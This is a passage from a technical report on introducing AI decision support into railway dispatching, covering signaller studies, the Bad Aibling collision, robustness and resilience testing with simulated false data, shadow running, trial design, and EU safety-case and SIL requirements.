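ARS made the work easier even after the closure, which is a good argument for automation. But workload rose by 1.9 points with ARS and by only about 1.1 with the other two methods. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers who had been watching needed extra effort to get back into the task. Two of the six signallers scored higher with the fixed routes than with ARS, and the average difference between those two methods was not statistically significant. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so the results don't show which method worked best during the disruption.

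The signallers also used reminders, a safety device, to stop ARS from making decisions they didn't want. A *reminder* is a block that a signaller places on a signal or piece of track on the screen so that no route can use it. Signallers had to protect the closed platform under all three methods, yet they spent about 14 seconds per 15 minutes on reminders with ARS and only two or three seconds with the other two methods. Using reminders this way works, but a colleague who takes over the desk may not know which ones protect a closed track and which only steer ARS.

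Signallers can do this well only if they can predict what ARS will do. *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) reports the same research group's interviews with ten users, in which understanding and predicting the system, or failing to, were important themes. The interviews also suggested that ARS had reduced physical work but might have increased mental work, because signallers had to think ahead of it. In 90-minute observations of experienced signallers at four British centres, some intervened much more than others even when the traffic was similar. Understanding ARS was the strongest factor in their trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability matters most. A dispatcher who knows that an AI tool is good on average still needs to know when it is likely to be wrong.

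A level crossing near Witham, in eastern England, shows how a gap in understanding can affect safety. The trade magazine Rail Engineer reports that drivers had complained about signals clearing late near the station. In response, staff used a "non-stopping" setting for trains due to stop there, which kept the crossing closed for longer. The signallers did not know how the setting affected the crossing's warning time. The designer of the route-setting software had also added a delay without realising that the interlocking already contained one, a mistake that a signaller could not have corrected by watching the trains.

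### Experiments with AI advice

Direct evidence on dispatchers who work with AI advice is scarce. AI4REALNET, an EU project on railways, power grids and air traffic, has written test protocols for workload, trust and user experience. The CORDIS report on the project's work up to September 2025 lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, but no results from tests with operators.

In an older experiment that Balfe and colleagues review, experienced air traffic controllers used software that detected conflicts between aircraft. Their performance improved only when the software found every conflict. Dispatching has a similar weakness, because staff who expect a warning symbol at each conflict may stop looking for unmarked ones.

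Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect GridOptions, the power-grid tool that sets out the case for and against several plans, to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on its advice, but they do not report measuring this. They also describe a proposed grid assistant that would raise an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, giving the operator time to take over. The early alarm suits dispatching well, more so than a detailed comparison of plans, because a dispatcher may have only two minutes before the trains meet.

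### Switching the AI off during a disruption

*Over-reliance* means accepting advice without enough checking. It can develop even in conscientious staff, because checking rarely finds an error. If 1 recommendation in 100 is bad, a dispatcher who sees 50 per shift will get a bad one every two shifts on average. *Under-use* means ignoring advice that would have helped, as happens with ADA-PMB when traffic is heavy. *Loss of skill* means staff dispatch less well by hand than they used to because they seldom do it.

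The three have different effects if the AI has to be switched off during a disruption. Suppose 30 conflicts arise every hour and a practised dispatcher can resolve 25 by hand. A dispatcher who was hardly using the tool carries on as before and has five unresolved conflicts after an hour. However, the trains may already be later than necessary because the dispatcher ignored good advice.

A dispatcher who relied heavily on the tool first has to work out where the trains are and why. If this takes 12 minutes, six conflicts build up, and ten are unresolved after an hour. The dispatcher may also keep following the last plan after it has gone out of date. If loss of skill means the dispatcher can resolve only 15 conflicts an hour by hand, 15 are unresolved after the first hour and 30 after the second. The catch-up delay happens only once, but lost skill slows every later decision. The railway may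 then have to cancel trains until the dispatcher can keep up.

The workload ratings from the London experiment suggest how hard such a handover could be. ARS kept running after the platform closed. If it had stopped then, the signallers' workload rating would presumably have risen from 1.77 to at least the 5.52 they reported when working by hand. The experiment didn't test this, and its half-hour sessions were too short to show loss of skill. A railway can reduce the risk by having dispatchers regularly work without the tool, including on busy days, although it then loses some of the punctuality the tool provides.

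### Bad Aibling, February 2016

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided on a single-track line in Bavaria, killing twelve people and injuring about 90. No AI was involved. The official investigation report, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2018), attributes the collision to several mistakes by the signaller.

Train 79505 was running more than five minutes late from Bad Aibling towards Kolbermoor, where it should have passed train 79506 coming the other way. According to System Bahn, a German railway website, the exit signal at Bad Aibling would not clear. The signaller then used a *substitute signal*, an extra light that allows a driver to pass a signal at stop. He used another at the next signal. Train 79506 left Kolbermoor on time at 06:45:02, and the trains collided just under two minutes later.

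Tests after the accident confirmed that the interlocking's protection against opposing trains worked. No substitute signal was recorded for train 79506, so it must have left on an ordinary signal, with a locked route. That route would have kept the Bad Aibling signal at stop. The interlocking was therefore almost certainly correct not to clear the signal, and the signaller had the authority to override it.

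His control panel gave him little help. It had no arrows showing which direction the line was reserved for, and it did not light up the line between the stations when someone set a route onto it. When a train occupied a section, the panel could show part of that section as clear. A 1984 instruction called for a direction control that signallers operate themselves, but required changes to existing equipment only as funds allowed. The investigators also criticise inadequate local instructions and rules that were difficult to apply.

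The signaller recognised the danger and made two emergency calls. Both went to a group that included neighbouring signallers and maintenance staff but not the train drivers. To make a call, he had to hold down an emergency key and press one of two function keys with similar labels. In the yearly training, signallers usually practised the call to drivers in a calm setting and only talked through the call to the other group. Train 79505 reached an intermediate station 12 seconds after train 79506 had set off, and stood there for 27 seconds. A correct call during those 27 seconds would have reached train 79505 before it left the station.

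On paper, the signaller was well prepared. He had been qualified for this signal box since 1997 and had passed tests in 2010, 2012 and 2014. A supervisor had checked him ten times in each of the previous two years, most recently two weeks before the accident. But staff at this box rarely used the substitute signal. The counters recorded 12 uses in about three months, including the two that morning. The investigators also examined his playing of an online game. If AI takes over most dispatching decisions, manual dispatching could become as unfamiliar as the substitute signal was at this box.

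The accident also shows why a safety argument has to separate the authority to refuse an AI recommendation from the authority to override a red signal. If a dispatcher wrongly refuses a recommendation, the interlocking stays in place and the mistake normally delays trains by minutes. A signaller who overrides a red signal removes that protection, so a mistake can kill people. A similar error occurred two weeks after Bad Aibling, at Pinneberg near Hamburg, when a substitute signal let a regional train into an occupied section.

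An AI tool could help prevent this kind of mistake by showing that the signal was red because of an opposing train, but it could make the mistake more likely if it recommended sending the late train without knowing which routes were locked. System Bahn argues that safety must always come before smooth operation, and that if fallback procedures cause noticeable delay, the real problem is that the equipment fails too often. A tool that displays rising delay while staff work through a slow procedure puts pressure on them to shorten it.

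### Faults that people caught

People also notice faults that equipment misses. On the Cambrian line, a driver reported the missing speed restrictions, and at NS, staff noticed that the systems showed cancelled trains as running. In the London simulator, signallers routed trains around the closed platform because they could not rely on ARS to make the right decisions there.

In each case, people had information that the faulty or limited system lacked. The driver must have known from another source that a restriction was missing, since his display did not show it. But he reported it only after his train had gone through a restriction too fast, and NS staff noticed the false data almost an hour and a half after the technical repair. Both examples suggest that people are better at noticing a persistent fault than at stopping the first wrong movement.

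Such cases cannot establish whether people prevent more harm than they cause, because collisions are investigated at length, but nobody records it when a dispatcher rejects a bad recommendation. The accept and reject buttons planned for ADA-PMB could provide the missing records, if DB InfraGO also checks afterwards which of the accepted and rejected recommendations were wrong.

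## Testing resilience before deployment

Before any dispatcher relies on an AI system, developers can measure how it handles false data by running it in a simulator, corrupting its inputs, and recording how much worse it performs and how long it takes to recover. AI4REALNET, the EU project on railways, power grids and air traffic, has written a protocol for this, with the 62 indicators and 12 scenarios mentioned earlier. According to CORDIS, it assesses technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human decisions. The project applies its methods to six use cases across the three industries. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two campaigns.

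### False data, unchanged traffic

The robustness tests centre on a *perturbation agent*, a program that sits between the simulator and the AI system. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true state of the simulated world, *s*, from the observation *o* that the AI system receives. The perturbation agent replaces *o* with a false observation *o*′ and leaves *s* unchanged. The AI system's policy π then chooses the action π(*o*′), but the simulator applies this action to the true state *s* and calculates the reward *R*(*s*, π(*o*′)).

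To find the harm done by a false report about train A, developers run the same simulated hour twice, once with the false report and once with true data, and compare the results.

The comparison works only if everything else is identical, including the random breakdowns. Castagna and colleagues had to use two versions of the Flatland simulator, which had the same timetables and tracks but breakdowns at different times. This matters less when results are averaged over 50 runs, but in a single pair of runs an unlucky breakdown could look like the effect of a false report.

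A perturbation agent cannot imitate a real points failure, because such a failure changes the traffic itself. Developers need separate tests for these events, in which the AI system receives correct data about a disrupted railway.

AI4REALNET researchers have used three kinds of perturbation agent. The simplest makes random changes, as a faulty sensor or a poor connection would.

Another kind estimates gradients. The gradient attacks described earlier require access to the inside of the neural network, which a supplier may not allow. A tester can instead raise and lower one input slightly and record how the policy's preference changes:

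*g*_i ≈ (*f*(*o* + *h*e_i) − *f*(*o* − *h*e_i)) / 2*h*

Here *f* measures how strongly the policy prefers its current choice, e_i changes only input *i*, and *h* is the size of the change. If the inputs are one delay for each of 20 trains, this takes 40 extra calculations per decision. The agent then shifts every input in the harmful direction.

The third kind is an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, which is rewarded when the AI system loses reward. It can learn to set up a failure over several steps. On a single-track line, it might first make the policy send two eastbound trains into the passing place, and then hide one of them from the policy so that it lets a westbound train leave. An agent that searches only for the most harmful change to the current decision would not take the first step, because that step causes no delay.

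### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Let *r*_t be the reward at step *t* with true data and *r*′_t the reward with false data. The *reward lost* over a whole run is

*L* = Σ *r*_t − Σ *r*′_t

The share of *decisions changed* over *T* steps is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ [π(*o*′_t) ≠ π(*o*_t)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they are the same. The cleanest way to calculate *C* is to give the policy both observations at each step of the perturbed run. If testers compare the decisions of two separate runs instead, the traffic differs after the first wrong decision, and later decisions may differ for good reasons.

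Three more measures describe how a failure unfolds: the time from the start of the perturbation to the worst point, the time from that point to recovery, and the area between the two reward curves.

The following table uses invented numbers to show the train delay added in each five-minute period. The reward is the negative of this delay. The policy makes one decision per period, and the perturbation agent falsifies position reports from 10:10 to 10:25.

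| Period from | Delay with true data (min) | Delay with false data (min) | Difference | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 10:05 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 10:10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 10:15 | 4 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 10:20 | 4 | 16 | 12 | Yes |
| 10:25 | 5 | 13 | 8 | No |
| 10:30 | 4 | 9 | 5 | No |
| 10:35 | 4 | 6 | 2 | No |
| 10:40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 10:45 | 4 | 1 | −3 | No |

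Delay totals 42 minutes with true data and 72 with false data, so the reward lost is −42 − (−72) = 30 minutes. Three of the ten decisions changed, or 30 per cent. The worst period begins at 10:20, ten minutes after the perturbation started, and the difference returns to zero 20 minutes later, at 10:40. If each period counts as one unit of width, the area between the curves up to that point is 6 + 12 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 33. This exceeds the reward lost because the perturbed run had three minutes less delay in the last period, perhaps because a late train had by then avoided another conflict.

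In this example, the AI system's decisions were normal again from 10:25, as soon as the data were correct, but the trains needed another 15 minutes to recover. A slow recovery of the reward may therefore be due more to a crowded timetable than to the policy. Developers who want to improve the AI system should look at its decisions as well as the delays.

Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on how the reward is defined. The false data raised the delay by 71 per cent. If the developers had given the policy 100 points per period and subtracted the delay, its total would have been 958 without the false data and 928 with it. The policy would have kept 97 per cent of its reward in the same traffic.

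### The power-grid experiment of April 2025

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos tried all three kinds of perturbation agent on a simulated power grid. The AI system they tested had to relieve overloaded lines in a 14-bus grid, a small test network with 14 points where lines, power stations and consumers connect. The test had 35 episodes, each a separate stretch of simulated operation.

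Total reward and survival (how long the grid keeps running) mostly stayed above 90 per cent under random and gradient-based perturbation, but all three of the paper's main measures fell below 30 per cent under the trained adversary. A developer who had tested only with random faults would have concluded that the AI system was robust.

Random tests miss weaknesses that only rare inputs trigger. Suppose a dispatching policy makes a disastrous choice only when the reports of three particular trains are all wrong in the harmful direction. If each error has a 1 per cent chance and the errors are independent, random testing produces the combination once in a million decisions on average. At 200 conflicts a day, that would take almost 14 years. An adversary that has learned the pattern can produce these errors whenever the three trains meet.

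The number of runs matters even if random faults are the only concern. If a policy completes 35 random episodes without a collapse, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 8 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence.

The useful output of testing against a trained adversary is the list of inputs that caused the AI system to fail. Engineers can check whether a real fault or intruder could produce these inputs, and add a plausibility check or a rule in the runtime guard for those that are realistic. The test result does not estimate how often the system will fail in service, because the adversary may have had more access to the data than any real attacker would. A good result would not prove that the system is robust either, since the adversary might have been poorly trained.

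The method applies to railways because a dispatching policy also acts on observations that may be false. The percentages don't apply, because they depend on how the developers defined the reward, and because an overloaded grid can collapse in ways that a railway with a working interlocking cannot.

### Railway results so far

AI4REALNET has adapted its perturbation agents, which simulate cyber-attacks and failures, to each industry. But the CORDIS account of the work up to September 2025 gives no railway robustness figures. The CORDIS publication list for the project had 17 entries as of March 2026. About half concern power grids, and no title refers to perturbation tests on a railway. The list omits the Maze-Flatland paper by Castagna and colleagues, so it is incomplete and the results may exist elsewhere.

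Maze-Flatland is the project's main published railway result. Castagna and colleagues call it robust in the sense that it keeps working as traffic gets denser. The only disruptions in the tests were random breakdowns lasting 20 to 50 time steps, and the policies received correct information about them. False messages would be worth testing, because trains share their observations and a false report about one train could affect another's decisions.

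More evidence may come from a competition. *Flatland-RL*, a notice posted in May 2026, invites entries on rescheduling trains under random disruptions and describes the contest as part of AI4REALNET. Because these disruptions are also random, good results would not show how a trained adversary would affect performance.

### The gap between simulator and railway

Eichenberger, Baumberger and colleagues (2020) built Flatland, a simple railway simulator, because complex ones take so much computing time that researchers can try only a few ideas. Its simplicity makes it useful for discarding poor methods early, but a policy's score in Flatland is weak evidence of how much delay it would cause on a real line.

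Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AI as a game changer* describes a simulator that models railway operations at the level of individual tracks and signals. The programme adapted it for both training AI and checking the AI's quality. Using one simulator for both purposes is efficient, but a policy that learns to exploit an error in the simulator during training will then pass its tests by exploiting the same error.

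Small errors in a simulator also make the AI system look better than it is. Suppose ten plans would each cause 100 minutes of delay in reality, and the simulator's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of five minutes. A program that picks the plan with the lowest estimate will, on average, pick one that appears to cause about 92 minutes of delay. The eight-minute benefit is false, because the program has simply selected the plan whose delay the simulator underestimates most. The false benefit grows as the number of plans increases.

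Developers can reduce the problem by testing in a second simulator, built by a different team with different assumptions about braking, boarding times and drivers' reactions. If a policy does better than the dispatchers in one simulator but worse than them in the other, the developers have to find out which assumption explains the difference.

### Replaying recorded days

Recorded days contain combinations of delays that testers might not think to simulate. *Description of metrics and methodology used for assessment of KPI achievements* (Deiterding, 2023) sets out a forecast test based on recorded days for MOTIONAL, the European research project on traffic management. Testers choose recorded situations, have the software forecast where about 100 trains will be over the next two hours, and compare the forecast with where the trains were. The software passes if its forecast is more than five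 minutes off for fewer than 5 per cent of the trains.

With 100 trains, this allows four bad forecasts. Software that is wrong about 8 per cent of trains would still pass a single test about one time in eleven, if the errors were independent. In practice, one blocked line delays many trains together, so the results vary even more from day to day, and a railway needs to test over many days rather than on many trains. Deiterding also leaves cancelled trains out of the measure, which on a day of severe disruption may exclude the trains that are hardest to forecast.

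Replaying recorded traffic is less suitable for testing conflict warnings because a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If the software warns at 10:00 that trains A and B will meet, but a dispatcher had foreseen the same conflict and held B, the recording contains no conflict. Testers therefore have to compare the warnings with the dispatchers' decisions as well as with the trains' movements.

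Replay can test recommendations only up to the first decision where the policy and the dispatcher differ. After that, a simulator has to take over.

### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the AI system receives live data and makes recommendations that dispatchers do not see. Published results for AI dispatching tools are hard to find, but the method's strengths and limits follow from how it works.

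Shadow running is a good test of everything around the policy. Engineers can count how often a data feed stops, how often the optimiser runs out of time and how many plans the runtime guard would have blocked, and they can measure how long the system takes to restart. The system receives real data with all its faults, including those that developers left out of their simulator. If the system would recommend a track that closed last week, shadow running will probably reveal this without delaying a train.

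Shadow running cannot show what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the AI's advice when it differed from their own decisions. Suppose the system agrees with the dispatcher in 170 of 200 conflicts a day. Those 170 would have gone the same way without the AI. Any benefit or harm from the AI would come from the other 30, where the railway sees only the result of the dispatcher's choice. Experienced dispatchers can judge a sample of these cases without knowing which choice came from the AI, and a simulator can estimate the delays, but neither method can observe what the AI's choice would have caused.

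Shadow running is also a poor test of series of decisions. After each conflict, the AI system continues from the situation the dispatcher created, so it is never tested on the consequences of its own mistakes. A policy that tends to fill passing places would look harmless because the dispatchers keep them free, which makes shadow running a poor test for deadlock. It also provides no information about whether staff would come to accept bad advice without checking it.

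A short shadow run may include no severe disruption. If a line has six days of severe disruption a year, at random times, a three-month run has a 22 per cent chance of including none. A railway could end the trial after a set number of disruptions rather than on a set date.

### A limited area

Once dispatchers in one area act on the recommendations, the railway can measure their effect on real trains, and it can measure frequent effects quickly. Suppose the delay per conflict has a standard deviation of five minutes, and the railway hides the recommendations for a random half of the conflicts. To detect an improvement of 100 seconds, it needs about 140 conflicts in each half, which a busy area has within two days. A careful trial would take longer, because conflicts on the same day affect each other.

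Rare failures take far longer to test for than common ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system causes a deadlock in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conflicts, the railway needs about 30,000 conflicts without a deadlock. At 200 conflicts a day, that takes 150 days.

Results measured only inside the test area can look too good, because a system that minimises delay there may send trains out in an order that causes delays in neighbouring areas. The railway therefore has to count those delays too. Testing on a quiet branch line limits the damage from a bad recommendation, but provides few conflicts from which to learn.

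Trials of automatic trains follow a similar sequence. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports on a driverless system that moved from a laboratory prototype to a converted NS train, with stationary tests in a shunting yard. Dispatching has no equivalent of these yard tests, because a dispatching system only has decisions to make when several trains need the same track.

The test format these projects use can still be applied to AI in traffic management. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) gives every regional line scenario preconditions, numbered steps and an expected outcome, and uses the same scenarios for laboratory, integration and on-site tests. A dispatching scenario could begin with a late train A and a frozen position feed, and require the screen to mark A's position as uncertain within a minute. By running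 the same scenario at each stage, engineers could tell whether a failure on site was already present in the laboratory.

### Wider roll-out

A wider roll-out adds track layouts, timetables and dispatchers that the pilot did not include. If the railway introduces the system to areas in random order, it can compare those that already have it with those still waiting, under the same weather and timetable. It learns most if it changes one thing at a time, because when a new area, a new software version and automatic route setting all arrive in the same month, nobody can tell which of them caused an increase in delay.

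Some risks arise only after roll-out. If one area loses its AI system during a pilot, neighbouring control rooms can lend staff and take over some telephone calls. But if ten areas use the same software and the same input stops all ten systems, as happened with the two NATS computers, every area needs help at once. Ten successful pilots would not test this, because the other areas would be working normally during each one.

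The railway has to check whether it has enough dispatchers to cope if the AI system fails in every area at once. Suppose it has ten areas, each needs two extra dispatchers when the system stops, and four are kept in reserve. The reserve is enough for two areas, so eight would have no help if all ten failed. To reduce the risk of simultaneous failure, the railway could run different software in some areas, or update areas on different days so that a faulty version does not reach them all together.

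### Switching the system off on purpose

Safety arguments for AI dispatching usually rely on people taking over when the system stops. The most direct way to test this is to switch the system off and measure what happens, first in a training simulator, then on the railway during a quiet hour, and finally in busy traffic.

The measures from the perturbation tests also apply here. The railway records how long the delay takes to peak and how long traffic takes to return to normal. It should also count the conflicts each dispatcher resolves per hour. If more conflicts arise than the dispatcher can resolve, the railway needs a plan for which trains to cancel.

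How well staff perform in a drill depends on how realistic it is. If they know when the system will stop, they can study the traffic beforehand and skip the hardest part, which is working out where all the trains are. Managers may also put extra people on duty. An unannounced drill is more informative, but in busy traffic it causes real delays and could contribute to the kind of overload it is meant to prevent. Running surprise drills in a simulator with recorded traffic avoids these problems, although staff will know that no passengers are waiting.

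A complete drill includes the return to normal operation, because the systems at NS and on the Cambrian line came back with wrong data. Before switching the AI system back on, staff should compare its traffic data with the interlocking's indications. Testers can plant an error, such as a cancelled train that the software still shows as running, and see whether staff find it.

A drill tests only the people on duty that day. If a control centre has 40 dispatchers and each should practise twice a year, it needs 80 individual exercises a year. New dispatchers may never have worked without the AI system. Every exercise should include the actual keys, screens and telephone numbers, to prevent mistakes like the misdirected emergency calls at Bad Aibling.

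### Who sets the pass marks

Tjhay and colleagues leave the thresholds for acceptable robustness and resilience to future work. Their measures can therefore be used to compare how much reward AI systems lose, but not to judge whether any system is good enough. This problem is common in railway AI. In a presentation on AI that detects obstacles and signals for driverless regional trains, the German research project safe.trAIn (2025) lists unclear assessment requirements among the main difficulties.

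Where pass marks exist, they often serve a purpose other than deciding whether a system is ready to deploy. Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, the rules for a 2026 competition, sets a cutoff that ends an entry's evaluation when fewer than 25 per cent of trains complete their journeys in a group of five scenarios. The cutoff saves computing time but is too low for a railway to use as a standard of service. The rules also combine safety and punctuality in a single score, with a penalty factor of 250 for a collision and 1 for delay at the destination, so an entry can make up for a collision by being punctual elsewhere. Each train's total penalty is limited to the number of time steps, so a penalty of 250 would count as only 200 in an episode of 200 steps. Such a score is useful for ranking entries, but a railway has to judge safety separately.

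The MOTIONAL project takes its performance targets from the EU rail research programme and its own funding agreement. Besides a limit for forecasts, they set a limit of 60 seconds for producing a conflict-free two-hour plan for 100 trains. None of the targets for real-time traffic management covers false or missing data, so a system could meet them all and still fail badly when a position feed freezes.

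The document also sets different accuracy targets for passenger forecasts in different chapters. One chapter requires 65 per cent accuracy a week ahead and 80 per cent an hour ahead, while a later one requires 50 and 65 per cent. The method for testing traffic forecasts uses recorded traffic, but the document lists expert judgement of early results as the way to validate them. The experts are project partners. Deiterding's employer, Hacon, later demonstrated its own software in the project. A review team checks the experts' reasoning, but Deiterding acknowledges that such judgements can be "massively biased".

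A railway can avoid some of these problems by setting its pass marks before the tests begin and having someone other than the supplier approve them. The infrastructure manager is well placed to approve the marks for delay because it answers to train operators for the service. It can base them on how its dispatchers perform in the same scenarios without AI. If dispatchers take 25 minutes to restore normal traffic after a position feed fails, a dispatcher working with the AI system should take no more than 25 minutes.

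Each kind of perturbation needs its own pass mark, just as each difficult condition needs its own minimum score. A policy that kept 95 per cent of its reward under random faults, 92 per cent under gradient-based changes and 28 per cent under a trained adversary would still pass a test that required only an average of 70 per cent.

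## The safety case and official approval

A railway in the European Union that plans a significant change to its system must assess the risks using the *common safety method* in Regulation 402/2013. The change can be technical, operational or organisational (Ladj and Boussif, 2025, *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*). An AI dispatching tool can be all three, since it may bring new software, new procedures and fewer dispatchers per shift. The railway itself judges whether a change is significant, partly by how new and complex it is and how serious a failure could be, and must record its reasons.

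If the change is significant, the railway describes the system and its boundaries and lists the foreseeable hazards in a *hazard log*. For each hazard with more than a negligible risk, it then has three ways to show that the risk is acceptable.

| Way to accept a risk | What the railway shows | Example in dispatching |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It follows established rules that control the hazard | Building the link to the interlocking to a recognised signalling standard |
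| Reference system | The new system is at least as safe as a comparable one in use | Comparing a new rule-based route-setting program with one that has run for years |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated severity and frequency of harm stay within an accepted limit | Estimating how often wrong advice after a signal failure would put two trains in one section |

An independent assessment body checks whether the railway has applied the method properly and whether the results are sound. It writes a report, but the railway remains responsible for the change. This check can fail, as it did on the Cambrian line, where the assessor did not notice that a requirement was missing.

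### An inspection robot goes through the method

*Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes what Deutsche Bahn found when it worked through the three options for ARGO, a robot that drives under high-speed trains in the workshop and photographs them. A learned model compares each photograph with normal ones and scores how unusual it looks. A torn cable, for example, can make a photograph look unusual.

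A code of practice was found for only one part of the system, the ordinary software. The robot is neither signalling nor on-board equipment, but Deutsche Bahn's safety department treats it as comparable and applies EN 50716, the railway software standard, to that software. The supplier has to meet every requirement that is mandatory for the chosen safety integrity level (SIL) and justify leaving out any that are highly recommended. For the learned model, a search through rulebooks from the rail, car, aviation and medical industries found none that covered the whole task.

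Walter and Hegemann found no reference system either. A Finnish scanner and a Swiss camera train do similar work, but they help human inspectors rather than replace them. The remaining option was explicit risk estimation. Walter and Hegemann break each safety goal down into smaller claims until the supplier can support each one with evidence. The claims cover topics such as data quality, labelling, testing and monitoring. Most of them are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the set is complete.

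A learned dispatching policy is in much the same position. British automatic route setting does a similar job and has been in service for decades, but it follows programmed rules, so its record is weak evidence about a policy whose rules nobody can read.

### Why a learned model fits the standards badly

Three European standards supply most of the detail. EN 50126 describes the safety work at each stage of a system's life, from concept to removal. EN 50129 sets out what the safety case for an electronic signalling system must contain, including the system definition, the management of quality and safety, and the technical proof. EN 50716 covers how developers write and test the software.

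*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) states that EN 50126 does not yet address machine learning and that EN 50716 describes the problems of machine learning only in general terms, in an annex. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) identifies three places where the usual methods fail. That paper is about obstacle detection, but the same problems arise with trains A and B at the single-track section.

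The first is *traceability*. In a conventional program, the requirement "hold A if it will arrive after 10:05" is implemented in a particular line of code that a reviewer can check. In a neural network, the same behaviour results from thousands of trained values that all affect other decisions too.

*Coverage*, the share of the code that tests run, is also less informative for a neural network. The conventional program has one branch that sends A first and one that sends B first, so two tests can run all of its code. If no test runs a third branch, engineers know that a test or a requirement is missing. A neural network performs the same calculations for every input, so a single random test can run almost all of its code without revealing anything about the situations it handles badly.

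Finally, standards call for people to verify requirements by reading them. Nobody can read a trained network for errors or contradictions, so verification has to rely mostly on testing.

As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad discuss dividing the operating conditions into many small sets and specifying and testing the behaviour in each. For dispatching, one set could be "one blocked track, two late freight trains, all signals working". The number of sets is a difficulty, because ten characteristics with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. Walter and Hegemann point to a smaller selection of tests in which every pair of values from different characteristics appears at least once. A few dozen tests are enough for this, and studies of conventional software found that many failures depend on only one or two characteristics. The method is less convincing for dispatching, because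 a learned policy may fail because of five small delays at once.

### 34,000 years without a failure

If engineers cannot prove a model correct by reading it, they might try to establish its failure rate by testing. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues list the tolerable hazard rates for each SIL in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper from the train manufacturer Alstom. The table adds the hours of testing without a dangerous failure needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system stays below the upper limit for each SIL. As before, the time is ln 20, or about 3, divided by that limit.

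| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

One dangerous failure during the test raises the test time required for SIL 4 from 300 million hours to about 474 million. If developers correct the fault, they also create a new version, and strictly speaking its test starts again from zero.

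Simulation shortens the test. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running a thousand times faster than real time, can simulate 300 million hours of operation in twelve and a half days, but the result would show only that the policy rarely fails in the simulator.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these rates with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. At 200 decisions a day, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time makes a mistake every 12 hours on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger of dispatching tools, because most wrong train orders only cause delay, but it shows why nobody can use a model's accuracy as evidence of a SIL.

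A different measure suits functions that a railway rarely needs. The *probability of failure on demand* is the share of occasions on which a function fails when something calls for it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this is below 1 per cent, testers need *n* successes in a row, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 299. With one failure, they need 473 demands. The hourly rate of harm can still be low, because it also depends on how often a demand arises. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses 1 per cent of such obstacles, it misses one about every million hours.

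The demands have to be independent. Three hundred video images of the same fallen tree count as little more than one demand, and as many conflicts from one snowy afternoon are equally poor evidence about the rest of the year.

### Moving the safety claim to a guard

Thomas and Conrad expect that careful specification and testing could bring a learned component to *basic integrity*, the level for software without a safety integrity level (SIL), or perhaps to a low SIL. Most safety-critical uses need higher integrity, which Thomas and Conrad suggest achieving through the system architecture, for example by pairing the learned component with a conventional one that checks it.

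Suppose an AI system sends about eight route requests an hour and the railway accepts one dangerous movement in 100 million hours. If the safety case depends on the AI being right, no more than one request in about 800 million may be dangerous. Showing this would take some 2.5 billion requests without a dangerous one. If the safety case depends on the interlocking instead, engineers can assume that the AI might request anything at any time. They then prove that the interlocking's logic rejects every conflicting route and calculate its hardware failure rate from data on its parts.

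The AI system still needs testing, but for service rather than safety, and a few months of decisions can be enough for that.

This argument covers only hazards for which the guard has a rule and correct data. It also requires a simple guard, and none is available for obstacle detection. No list of rules can describe everything that might lie on a track, so part of the safety claim has to depend on the learned model.

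### The safe.trAIn safety argument

safe.trAIn, the German project on driverless regional trains, tried to build such a claim. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a presentation by one of the project's Siemens researchers, gives the target as "overall as good as driver". The project translated this into a 1 per cent probability of failing to detect a person or a heavy obstacle on the track. In the formula below, TP is the number of obstacles the system detects and FN the number it misses:

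probability of failure on demand = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

How well drivers perform is still disputed. Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study that found drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. This is compatible with the 1 per cent target because a driver can detect an obstacle without being able to stop before it. But "as good as a driver" could therefore justify very different requirements. Thomas and Conrad also cite an earlier analysis that gave some automated driving functions requirements from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

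Zeller presents the target as a comparison with a reference system, whereas Thomas and Conrad discuss it under explicit risk estimation. An assessor would want to know which method applies, because the comparison requires data on drivers, while explicit risk estimation requires data on obstacles and accidents.

The project based its safety argument on five kinds of support: controlled development processes, different types of sensor and detector that check each other, an understanding of why the model reacts as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service. Each is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others. The detectors can compensate for each other only if they do not all fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

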